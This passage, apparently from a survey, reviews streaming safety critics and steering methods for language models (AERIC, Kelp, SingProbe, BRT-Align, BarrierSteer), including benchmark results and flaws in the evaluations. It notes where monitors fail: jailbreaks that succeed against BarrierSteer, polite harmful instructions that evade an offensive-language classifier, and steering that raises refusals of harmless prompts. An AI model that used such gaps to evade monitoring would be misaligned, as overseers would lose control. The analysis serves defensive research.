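*g*ₜ = *f*ₜ − α*c*ₜ + β*r*ₜ

Park and colleagues chose the constant weights α and β from a short list by testing on development data. The next table shows two made-up replies with the same hazard score, using α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Reply | *f* | *c* | *r* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
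| Drifting toward dangerous advice | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Intense but supportive | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 |

The system then smooths the combined score with an exponential moving average that gives the newest token a weight of 0.3, and it raises a flag when the average reaches the threshold. The main threshold for Qwen3-8B was about 1.39. If the average starts at zero and every token scores 3.5, the average passes that threshold at the second token.

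Each of AERIC's three heads has 128 weights and one bias, for a total of 387 trained parameters. The residual head's bias cancels in the loss along with *p*, so training can change only the other 386. The fixed projections and scaling factors add about 1.6 million stored numbers for Qwen3-8B, or 6.1 megabytes.

AERIC adds little delay because it is small. On 63 harmful prompts with answers of up to 64 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's average response time by 2.34%, from about 1,163 to 1,191 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters that checks each new token, raised the average by 79.40%.

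### AUROC on finished answers

Park and colleagues tested AERIC on two datasets of labelled answers. DiaSafety has 1,094 test cases in which the safety of a chatbot's reply often depends on the conversation. Harmful Advice has 550 cases in which each sentence may look reasonable even though the advice as a whole is dangerous. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Critic or guard | DiaSafety AUROC | Harmful Advice AUROC |
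|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.7143 [0.6838, 0.7430] | 0.8582 [0.8217, 0.8928] |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.7181 [0.6882, 0.7468] | 0.8287 [0.7855, 0.8689] |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.6830 [0.6514, 0.7132] | 0.8219 [0.7827, 0.8581] |
| WildGuard | 0.6855 [0.6585, 0.7121] | 0.6784 [0.6568, 0.7011] |

AERIC has the highest scores on both datasets, but its lead over Qwen3Guard is small and the intervals overlap. Because the critics scored the same answers, a case-by-case comparison would have been a more sensitive test, but the results don't include one. In average precision, a related measure, Qwen3Guard was slightly ahead of AERIC's Qwen3-8B version on DiaSafety (0.6411 against 0.6341). It is still impressive that a monitor with 387 parameters, trained mostly on explicit harm, does about as well on implicit harm as a guard model with billions.

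Each answer's score is the smoothed average at its last token. With a weight of 0.3, the final ten tokens account for 97% of that average. These results therefore show how well AERIC judges a finished answer from its ending, but not that it can forecast harm.

Results for the separate heads on Qwen3-8B point the same way:

| Heads used | DiaSafety AUROC | Harmful Advice AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.6839 | 0.6873 |
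| Hazard and support | 0.6993 | 0.8430 |
| Hazard, support and residual | 0.7143 | 0.8582 |

On its own, the hazard head matches Qwen3Guard on DiaSafety but does much worse on Harmful Advice. Nearly all of the improvement on Harmful Advice comes from the support head, which learned to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. This is unsurprising because the hazard labels are 0 after the onset, and a harmful answer usually ends after that point.

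### Most flags come by the eighth token

A second test measured how early AERIC raises flags while the main model is writing. The prompts were 320 direct harmful requests from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench, a set of socially harmful requests. The main model was instructed to answer directly, without refusals or safety disclaimers.

| Main model and prompts | AERIC, by token 8 | AERIC, by token 64 | Qwen3Guard, by token 8 | Qwen3Guard, by token 64 |
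|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 4.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 6.0% | 29.6% |

AERIC flags far more of these prompts than Qwen3Guard, but the two systems weren't set to the same false positive rate. AERIC's threshold allowed it to flag up to 10% of safe examples, while Qwen3Guard used its built-in decision rule. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard flagged only 0.06% of replies to harmless questions about subjects such as maths and programming. Those questions are probably easier than AERIC's safe examples, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, some of AERIC's advantage almost certainly comes from its looser threshold.

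On Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the flags that AERIC raised within 64 tokens came by token 8, when the reply may contain little more than "Here are the steps". AERIC may have correctly forecast that harm was close, since a direct answer to a harmful request often becomes harmful within a sentence. But it may only have detected the harmful prompt, because every activation in the reply also carries information about the prompt.

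The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. All the prompts were harmful, the main model had instructions not to refuse, and a flag counted as a success whether or not the answer was harmful. A critic that read only the prompt could have produced similar numbers.

Other streaming critics have also flagged unsafe replies very early. *PGuard* (2026) flagged 86.3% of the unsafe replies it detected within the first 10% of their tokens, and the critic built with FineHarm needed only the first 18% of an answer on average. These figures are hard to interpret because most unsafe answers in existing datasets become harmful near the beginning, as the Ant Group lab points out.

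### What the main model's activations reveal before it replies

A critic can get a lot of information before the main model writes its first token. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using reworded or disguised versions of harmful and harmless requests. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply.

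To compare a probe fairly with the main model's refusals, researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Reading activations just before the reply, the best kind of probe caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. AERIC's comparison with Qwen3Guard would have been more convincing with thresholds matched in this way.

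The researchers then checked whether the probes were measuring how harmful the request was or detecting that the model was about to refuse it. They looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. If both models' probes measured only the harmfulness of the request, their scores wouldn't depend on which model refused. But just before the reply, each model's scores tracked whether that model refused. Part of the apparent gain also came from refusals that the researchers' keyword search had missed.

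The activations at the end of the user's request were largely independent of the model's decision to refuse. But at that point, the probes did no better than text classifiers trained on the same examples, and one published detector did worse than a classifier based on word counts.

Mishra and colleagues didn't test AERIC, but their results show that an early flag could reflect the request or the model's plan for the reply and carry no information about where the text is going. A critic that responds to the model's plan to refuse would be especially unhelpful, because it would flag safe replies. AERIC's support head, which learned from harmless answers to harmful prompts, should reduce that problem.

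However, Liu, Liu and colleagues report in *TrajGuard* that in jailbreak attacks, activations during generation carry stronger and more stable signs of risk than the prompts do. As the main model answers a jailbreak prompt, its activations move gradually closer to a harmful region. Jailbreak prompts often hide their purpose, so the reply may add more information than it does for HarmBench's direct requests.

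### Sampling the rest of the answer

A better test of forecasting stops the main model while its answer is still safe, records the critic's score, and then lets the model finish the answer several times. The share of unsafe endings shows how risky the answer was at that point. The Ant Group lab did this with SingProbe, a critic that reads activations from three layers of its main model, Ling-3.0-flash. The lab took 500 prompts, each with a safe opening to the answer, generated eight endings for each, and used a separate guard model to judge the endings.

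About 2% of endings were unsafe after the openings SingProbe scored lowest, compared with 43% after those it scored highest. The openings contained no harmful text, so SingProbe wasn't just detecting harm that had already appeared. But 350 of the openings came from answers that had originally turned unsafe and 150 from safe ones, and their prompts differed. Some of the increase could therefore come from SingProbe detecting which prompts were dangerous.

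The lab's next experiment used 16 starting points, each with a fixed prompt and opening. From each one, the main model wrote 24 different 64-token passages, and then eight endings for each passage. Removing the half of the passages that SingProbe scored highest lowered the share of unsafe endings from about 76% to 53%, so about 99% of the endings in the removed half must have been unsafe. Passages with almost entirely unsafe endings probably already contained harmful text, so this result looks more like detection than forecasting.

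The strongest test would combine the two experiments by comparing different safe passages written from the same prompt. SingProbe's first result makes it plausible that activations can signal harmful text before it appears. AERIC has no comparable result, so its forecasting claim remains largely untested.

Some systems learn directly from sampled endings. *ProbGuard* (2026), which reads the main model's output probabilities instead of its activations, defines risk as the probability that the rest of the answer becomes unsafe. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues train a text-based guard to predict how harmful the likely continuations are. This avoids the need for exact onset labels, but generating and judging many endings takes a lot of computation. BRT-Align's value function also scores the rest of an answer.

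### A false alarm in every ten safe conversations

Park and colleagues set AERIC's threshold to flag as many harmful answers as possible in the first 16 tokens while flagging at most 10% of safe ones, a limit they call the safe-trigger budget. On the data used to set the threshold, the Qwen3-8B version flagged 10.0% of safe answers and 89.8% of harmful ones.

If 100 in every million conversations are harmful and AERIC catches 64% of them, as it did on HarmBench, then at a 10% false alarm rate only about one flag in 1,600 would be correct. That false alarm rate is about 200 times the share of live queries that Claude's cascade flagged (0.05%), and no popular chatbot could cut off that many answers.

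AERIC's false alarm rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than the reported rate. Park and colleagues measured it only on data from the same sources as the training examples, and the harmful-prompt tests included no safe prompts. The share of harmful cases that AERIC flagged within 16 tokens fell from 89.8% on the original data to 58.8% on HarmBench, so its scores behave differently on new prompts. In Gao's experiment with an agent, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced nearly 20%. But the rate could also be lower, because ordinary requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas are probably easier to recognise as safe than the examples in a safety dataset.

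Halving the allowed false-alarm rate to 5% modestly reduced the share of harmful answers AERIC caught on the original data, to 76.6%. But 5% is still far too high for stopping answers automatically. Much lower rates are possible on easy material. SingProbe flagged between 0.01% and 0.04% of replies to harmless questions in five datasets, depending on the main model. It would be useful to know how AERIC does on the same questions, and how both critics do on sensitive but legitimate requests for advice.

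A 10% rate could be acceptable if each flag only sent the conversation to a stronger classifier. But AERIC's early flags would make that second check difficult, because after eight tokens the stronger classifier would mostly be classifying the prompt. Delaying the check until there was more text would either make the user wait or let them see part of the answer before the check was complete.

### Stopping early without forecasting

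A critic that detects harm only after it has begun can still be useful if it stops the answer soon afterwards. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) train small probes on one layer near the middle of the main model to score every token. The system can combine these scores to assess the whole answer, or use them during generation to stop or change it. Each check takes less than a millisecond.

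The probe reproduces most of the decisions of a strong guard model, and the researchers describe it as a substitute designed for speed rather than accuracy. That goal is more modest than AERIC's and easier to test. However, agreement with the guard isn't the same as accuracy, because a probe that agrees with the guard also repeats its mistakes.

The guide to using the probe covers which layer to read, where to set the threshold, and how often to run it. Checking every tenth token, for example, would cut the number of checks by 90%, but could let up to nine more harmful tokens through. Shu and colleagues also show that the linear part of the probe defines a direction in the main model's activations, which the system can use to steer the answer as well as score it.

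### Why finished text is a poor test

In October 2025, Li, Wu and colleagues, the team behind Kelp, criticised most tests of streaming critics for using finished answers that people or older models had written. The main model only read these answers, so the tests couldn't measure how much harmful text the critic would stop when the main model was writing its own answers.

AERIC's AUROC results, published seven months later, have the same weakness. DiaSafety dates from 2022, before Qwen3-8B existed, so Qwen3-8B cannot have written the dataset's labelled replies. AERIC's tests on harmful prompts do use the main model's own answers, but those answers are not labelled for harm.

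The Kelp team built the StreamGuardBench benchmark to fix the problem. Ten open models answered prompts from four safety datasets, giving 268,000 labelled pairs. The team used the language model Kimi K2 as the main judge of whether answers were harmful, but the creators of the S-Eval dataset supplied the labels for answers to its prompts. The researchers could then test a critic for each main model on answers that model had written.

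Kelp, which the team later renamed *PlugGuard*, has about 20 million trained parameters and keeps a memory that it updates at every token:

*s*′ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ)*s*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ*ŝ*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ₋₁ is the previous memory, *ŝ*ₜ is a proposed new one, and *z*ₜ contains learned weights between 0 and 1. The update resembles an exponential moving average whose weights change with the text, so the memory can change quickly when there is clear evidence of harm and barely change when the words are ambiguous.

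Kelp also has a forecasting step, which pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it has just moved:

*s*ₜ = *s*′ₜ + Δ(*s*′ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁)

When Kelp is running, Δ is 1/2048, so this step adds less than 0.05% of the latest change, which is too little to forecast much. Kelp's strong results must come from its memory and training.

Kelp's training uses one label per answer. The loss treats the first ten tokens as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, it discourages frequent changes in the score and any fall in the estimated risk. Treating the first ten tokens as harmless teaches the critic not to flag an answer just because the prompt is harmful, a sensible precaution that AERIC's hazard labels lack. But it also mislabels those tokens when an answer is harmful from its first sentence.

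The team measured F1 in two ways on WildGuard prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the main model. One used only the critic's score at the last token. The other flagged an answer if any token's score passed the threshold, as a live system would.

| Critic | F1, last token | F1, any token |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the latest activation | 24.1% | 49.8% |
| With Kelp's memory | 84.3% | 50.9% |
| With Kelp's training loss | 66.7% | 41.2% |
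| With both | 84.6% | 83.3% |

The results for the memory-only critic strongly support the team's criticism. This critic is almost as good as the full system at judging a finished answer, but much worse when any token can raise a flag. Testing only the final score would not have revealed the difference.

A critic's performance also depends on which model wrote its training answers. A critic for Qwen3-8B worked almost as well when trained on answers from the related Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-8B's own, but noticeably worse with answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance dropped most in the streaming results. Training on a mix of answers from several models recovered much of the difference.

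In a test on WildGuard prompts, Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a general helpfulness score fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. Generating 1,024 tokens took 1.88% longer. But the team replaced each flagged answer entirely with a refusal, even if the flag came after harmful text had appeared. In a live chat, the user might already have read that text. StreamGuardBench has no onset labels, so it can't be used to measure how often this would happen.

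The Ant Group lab's benchmark, SingStreamBench, marks where unsafe text begins. Its makers split each answer into sentences and had a language model judge the text up to the end of each sentence, stopping at the first unsafe point. They checked 210 cases by hand. Some cases pair a harmful request with a safe refusal, and others continue a safe opening with safe text, so a critic that reacts only to the prompt will raise false alarms. AERIC could be tested on these cases.

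The lab also compared Kelp's training loss with its own and with the softmax-weighted loss from Claude's classifier, using the same data and critic design for all three. Averaged over SingStreamBench, a larger version of it and FineHarm, Kelp's loss separated harmful answers from harmless ones best, with an AUROC of 0.991. At separating harmful tokens from harmless ones, it scored 0.919, compared with about 0.948 for the other two and 0.923 for ordinary training with equal weights. The comparison left out Kelp's memory, so the full system might do better. But the lower token score fits the way the loss works, since it labels only the two ends of an answer and not the point in between where the harm begins.

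## Scoring the path toward harm with a learned value function: BRT-Align

BRT-Align estimates the lowest safety score that the text will reach at any point in the rest of the reply, whereas AERIC forecasts whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. If the estimate is too low, BRT-Align can change the main model's activations. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) adapted the idea from reachability analysis, which control engineers use to work out which states of a car or an aircraft will lead to a crash.

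### Margins and the backward reachable tube

Karnik and Bansal treat the main model's layer-20 activations at successive tokens, *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂, …, as a path that starts at the prompt's activation. They call the harmful region of activation space the failure set and define a margin, ℓ(*z*), that is positive outside this set and zero or negative inside it.

The margin comes from an existing classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability *c* of being offensive, the margin is 0.5 − *c*. A probability of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4, and a probability of 0.7 gives −0.2.

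The value of a state is the lowest margin on the rest of the path:

*V*(*z*ₜ) = min(ℓ(*z*ₜ), ℓ(*z*ₜ₊₁), …, ℓ(*z*_T))

Here *T* is the last token of the reply. A value of zero or less means that the path enters the failure set now or later. All states with such values make up the backward reachable tube, which gives BRT-Align its name.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly without seeing the rest of the reply, so Karnik and Bansal trained a neural network to predict it from the current activation. For Llama2-7b, the layer sizes they list imply that this network has about 68 million parameters, far more than AERIC's 387 but only about 1% as many as Llama2-7b itself.

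### Working backward from the last token

The training targets come from a Bellman recursion, a rule that calculates the value of each state from the value of the next one. At the last token, the value is just the margin. At every earlier token,

*V*(*z*ₜ) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*z*ₜ) + γ min(ℓ(*z*ₜ), *V*(*z*ₜ₊₁))

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the first term disappears and the value is the smaller of the current margin and the next value.

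Suppose a made-up reply has five tokens with margins 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. The classifier rates the text as offensive at token 4 but not at token 5. The value at token 5 is 0.2. The value at token 4 is the smaller of −0.2 and 0.2, which is −0.2, and passing this minimum backward gives tokens 1 to 3 a value of −0.2 as well.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
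| Value with γ = 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | −0.186 | −0.192 | −0.197 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Label from the final state only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A critic that had learned these values perfectly would raise a flag at the first token, three tokens before the offensive text.

Karnik and Bansal trained with γ = 0.99, which mixes a little of the present margin into the value at each step. This limits how early a warning can come. If the margin is a steady 0.4 until the text reaches −0.2, the value *k* tokens earlier is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.99ᵏ, which is negative only up to 40 tokens ahead. With a threshold of zero, even a perfect critic would give no warning earlier than that.

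RL-BRT-Align is the version that uses the recursion. A simpler version, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, labels every token with the margin of the finished reply, so in the example it would label the whole path safe even though the path went through the failure set. RL-BRT-Align starts from the trained weights of SAMPLE-BRT-Align and then learns the recursion.

### Steering by critic

BRT-Align leaves the activation alone when its value is above a threshold α. When the value is at or below α, the system tries random changes ε of length at most *R* and adds the one that gives the highest *V*(*z* + ε). The main model then continues from the altered activation. Karnik and Bansal call this a least-restrictive filter because it does not alter replies that the critic rates as safe.

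In BRT-Align, α was chosen separately for each main model, from 0 to 0.3. For Qwen2-1.5B it was 0.3, so steering starts once the critic predicts that the probability of offensive text will reach 20% at some point.

They also describe the changes as minimal, which is harder to accept. For Qwen2-1.5B, the chosen radius was 100, while the longest activation at that layer had a length of 80. For Falcon-7B, the radius was 120 and the longest activation was 117.5. For Llama2-7b, however, the radius was only about 4% of the longest activation. The rule selects only for the highest value, so it does not favor smaller changes over larger ones.

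The length of a change is a poor measure of its effect. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two changes of equal length can alter next-token probabilities by very different amounts. Their method steers the activation just before the main model turns it into token probabilities, and penalises each change by its estimated effect on those probabilities. They warn that unconstrained steering can push activations away from those the model produces naturally, which degrades the text.

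### Two earlier ways to steer

Karnik and Bansal compared BRT-Align with two earlier methods. The first is RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, presented in 2024. It also trains a value function on a frozen model's activations, but its value is the average reward expected at the end of the reply:

*V*(*s*ₜ) = E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁)]

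Here *s*ₜ is the state of the main model, and E is the average over the tokens it might choose next. The only reward comes after the last token. RE-Control steers the model by repeatedly moving the activation a small step in the direction that raises the value fastest. In the RE-Control paper's tests on Vicuna-7B, this raised the average reward from 5.894 to 6.214 and increased generation time from 0.60 to 0.85 hours. Two methods that instead adjust the choice of each token took 32 and 47 hours.

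The other is SaP, short for Safety Polytope. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) describe safe activations as the points inside a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each face is the boundary of a linear classifier, and an activation is safe only if it is on the safe side of every boundary. When an activation falls outside, SaP looks for a nearby point inside, using a few steps of numerical optimisation for each token.

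### Detection on five open models

The five main models were Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7b, Ministral-8B, Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The critics learned from replies to BeaverTails prompts. Karnik and Bansal tested them on other BeaverTails prompts and on two datasets that they had left out of training, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. Both versions of BRT-Align had much higher F1 scores than the earlier methods. Detailed results for Llama2-7b explain why:

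| Critic | Offensive replies flagged | Inoffensive replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 99.53% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 0% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98.48% | 24.98% |
| SAMPLE-BRT-Align | 96.01% | 16.05% |

SaP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control flagged nothing. These extremes suggest badly placed thresholds, and a critic with a bad threshold may still rank replies well. An AUROC would have shown whether these critics do, but Karnik and Bansal report only measures that depend on the threshold. SaP's creators reported 91.24% test accuracy on the same main model, using their own data.

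In Karnik and Bansal's comparison, RE-Control's reward was the same margin. If the main model always picks the most likely token, as they assume in their theory, only one ending is possible, and RE-Control's expected reward is the margin of the finished reply. SAMPLE-BRT-Align learns to predict the same quantity, yet it caught 96% of offensive replies and RE-Control caught none. Since the two networks' ideal outputs are the same, the gap must come from how they were trained, so it is weak evidence for reachability analysis itself.

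Both BRT-Align critics raise many false alarms. Llama2-7b gave offensive replies to 14.09% of BeaverTails prompts. At that rate, about 39% of RL-BRT-Align's flags and about half of SAMPLE-BRT-Align's would be correct.

Some of RL-BRT-Align's extra false alarms may result from how the test scored replies. The test counted a reply as offensive only if the classifier rated the finished text offensive. The five-token reply above would count as safe, so if RL-BRT-Align flagged it, that would count as a false alarm, even though the critic had correctly predicted that the text would pass through the failure set.

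The average position of RL-BRT-Align's first correct flag ranged from token 7 for Falcon-7B to token 12 for gpt-oss-20b. SAMPLE-BRT-Align's averages ranged from token 10 to token 29. Karnik and Bansal conclude that RL-BRT-Align anticipates harm by 7 to 10 tokens. But they counted these positions from the start of the reply and didn't report where the offensive words began, so the length of the warning is unclear. In one of their examples of an early flag, a footballer tells a story about a stranger in a restaurant, and the critic flags the text before the stranger insults him.

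### Safer replies and some odd ones

To test steering, Karnik and Bansal took the prompts that had led to offensive replies and measured how often each method produced an inoffensive reply instead:

| Main model | SaP | RE-Control | SAMPLE-BRT-Align | RL-BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
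| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

RL-BRT-Align had the highest safety rate on every model. The recursion made little difference on most of them, but it nearly doubled the rate on Falcon-7B, where SAMPLE-BRT-Align did slightly worse than SaP.

The next table gives coherence (the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the reply) and the average time to generate a reply.

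| Main model | Coherence: SaP | Coherence: RE-Control | Coherence: RL-BRT-Align | Seconds: SaP | Seconds: RE-Control | Seconds: RL-BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.466 | 1.56 | 3.03 | 0.79 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.607 | 0.602 | 0.523 | 1.75 | 5.76 | 0.91 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.550 | 0.558 | 0.416 | 1.94 | 4.09 | 1.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.586 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 2.08 | 3.30 | 1.00 |
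| gpt-oss-20b | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.487 | 2.67 | 11.73 | 2.40 |

BRT-Align is faster because it scores a batch of random changes instead of calculating gradients. Its replies are less coherent by this measure. Some of that drop is harmless, since a reply that moves away from an offensive prompt will resemble it less. But one steered reply from Llama2-7b, about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", is inoffensive but nonsensical.

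The safety rates look much less impressive when the test also includes prompts that had led to inoffensive replies. Across all prompts, RL-BRT-Align cut the share of offensive replies from 9.9% to 4.1% on Llama2-7b, but only from 1.9% to 1.7% on gpt-oss-20b. If it had fixed 67.4% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive replies and kept the inoffensive ones inoffensive, the share would have fallen to about 0.6%.

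A likely explanation is that steering moves borderline replies across the classifier's cut-off in both directions. A test that starts with only offensive replies counts the improvements but misses the replies that get worse. SaP and RE-Control show the same pattern on gpt-oss-20b. Each made about 40% of the offensive replies inoffensive, but the overall safety rate went from 98.1% to 98.0%. The comparison is rough because the full test used a single training run.

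Karnik and Bansal also chose α and *R* based on results on the BeaverTails test set, then included that test set in the final scores. They tuned RE-Control in the same way, so the scores for both methods are probably too high.

### What "guaranteed" means here

Karnik and Bansal write that the main model is "guaranteed to produce a harmful completion" if the lowest margin on the rest of the path is zero or less. This is true by definition, because calculating that minimum requires the whole reply. The critic only learns to estimate the minimum, and its estimate was wrong for a quarter of Llama2-7b's inoffensive replies.

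The theory also assumes greedy decoding, in which the main model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has a single path. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to many replies. If the most likely token has a 90% probability at every step, the model follows the greedy path for ten tokens only 35% of the time. The "worst case" in BRT-Align is therefore the worst moment in one reply, and a less likely reply to the same prompt could be much worse.

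BRT-Align also assumes that the current activation determines the next one, though the main model uses stored information about every earlier token too. Karnik and Bansal leave that information out because it grows with the text. A layer-20 activation contains a lot of context, so it may be a good summary. But if two conversations reach nearly the same activation and then continue differently, no function of that activation can be right about both.

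The most serious problem is the definition of harm. The same offensive-language classifier supplied the training labels and the labels used to check predictions, so a detection rate of 98% measures agreement with that classifier. The steering results have the same weakness, since the system pushes activations toward states predicted to score well on the classifier, which is then used to score the reply.

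Offensive language is also a poor stand-in for harm. UltraSafety consists of 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, but the classifier rated only 0.83% of Falcon-7B's replies to them as offensive. Falcon-7B has no refusal training, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low figure. Polite instructions for a serious crime could get past the classifier. BRT-Align also steered away from a reply in which gpt-oss-20b explained why a certain swear word is a noun. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments cover only offensive language, and note that other classifiers could supply the margin.

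Weaker guarantees are possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model produces harmful output, which allows for random token choices. But it too assumes an oracle that labels each text as harmful or harmless.

### Latent safety filters for robots

BRT-Align's recursion comes from robotics. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, the Skittles will spill whatever it does next, even though none have fallen out yet. A safety filter has to step in before a spill becomes unavoidable.

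It is hard to write an equation for spilling sweets, so the team trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into vectors and predicts how the robot's actions will change them. A classifier on those vectors supplied the margin. The value function then satisfies

*V*(*z*) = min(ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′))

where *z*′ is the predicted state after action *a*. The learned version has the same discount as BRT-Align's. In the team's tests, the filter detected unsafe states with an F1 of 0.984 and reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation.

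BRT-Align learns a value function that leaves out the maximum over actions. A negative value therefore means that harm will follow if nobody intervenes, whereas in the robot's case it means that no available action can prevent the failure. This difference is necessary because steering would be pointless if a negative value meant that nothing could prevent the harm.

Nakamura and colleagues caution that even with a perfect solution, their filter would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. They checked their method on a simple simulated car, whose state is a position and a heading, by comparing the learned unsafe region with a precise numerical solution. No such solution is available for activations with thousands of dimensions.

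Robotics researchers are still developing the approach. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies it to the commands that guide a walking robot.

### When the predicted future is wrong

A value function that learns from wrong predictions can be confidently wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this with a simulated car. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on normal driving, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With the existing filters, the car hit the obstacle because the filters reacted too late.

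Two common warning signs did not help. One filter compared the predictions of several networks, but the networks made similar mistakes, so their predictions agreed. Another checked whether the value function was consistent with its own training targets, but both were wrong in the same way.

Cao and Bansal instead measured the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state the robot then observed. When recent errors are large, their filter considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest value among them. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.3 and the filter intervenes at 0.15. If the lowest value in the range is 0.05, the filter intervenes, although the predicted state alone would have counted as safe.

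They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best older filter. It needed about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others. Cao and Bansal say the new filter gives no formal safety guarantee.

BRT-Align learns from replies that the main model wrote, so it doesn't need a world model to make its training data. It has a similar weakness when it steers, because the critic was trained on unaltered activations and steering may move them outside the range those replies covered. Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates also favours overestimates. BRT-Align has no counterpart to Cao and Bansal's check, which compares the predicted next activation with the real one, because it doesn't predict the next activation.

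### Newer value functions and barriers

Several newer methods for language models build on these ideas. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's value network and steering method but adds training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies a safety recursion to guardrails for AI agents.

BarrierSteer replaces the forecast with a rule for the next step. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a classifier *b*(*h*) that is positive for safe activations, and they use it as a control barrier function, a tool that keeps a moving system inside a safe region. When *b* falls below zero, the system replaces the latest step *u* from one activation to the next with the closest step that satisfies

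∇*b* · *u* + α*b* ≥ 0

The first term is the approximate change in *b*, and α here sets the strength of the correction. If *b* is −0.2 and α is 0.01, the new step must raise *b* by at least 0.002. If α is 0.5, it must raise *b* by at least 0.1. An exact formula gives the correction, so the system doesn't have to search for it. Steering took 2.4 milliseconds per affected token with Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for SaP.

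Tran and colleagues tested nine kinds of jailbreak and used a classifier built to judge harmful content, which is a better measure of safety than offensive language. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Main model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% |
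| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% |

SaP cut successful attacks on Qwen2-1.5B by more than three quarters here, although it had fixed only 11.7% of that model's offensive replies in Karnik and Bansal's test. That poor result may be due as much to the test as to SaP. BarrierSteer's training included examples of all nine kinds of attack, though for different harmful goals. A tenth attack, which was adaptive and not included in the training, still succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma-2-9B.

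Raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 0.1 on Qwen2-1.5B increased refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 29% to 60%. Even at 0.01, the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 24.94% to 12.95%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that BarrierSteer preserves the model's abilities. SaP caused a similar drop on that model, but neither method caused one on the other three models.

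Tran and colleagues prove that their correction moves activations toward the learned safe region, under assumptions about how activations change over one step. They state that this guarantee depends on the classifier capturing what is really unsafe, and that it covers activations, not the text.

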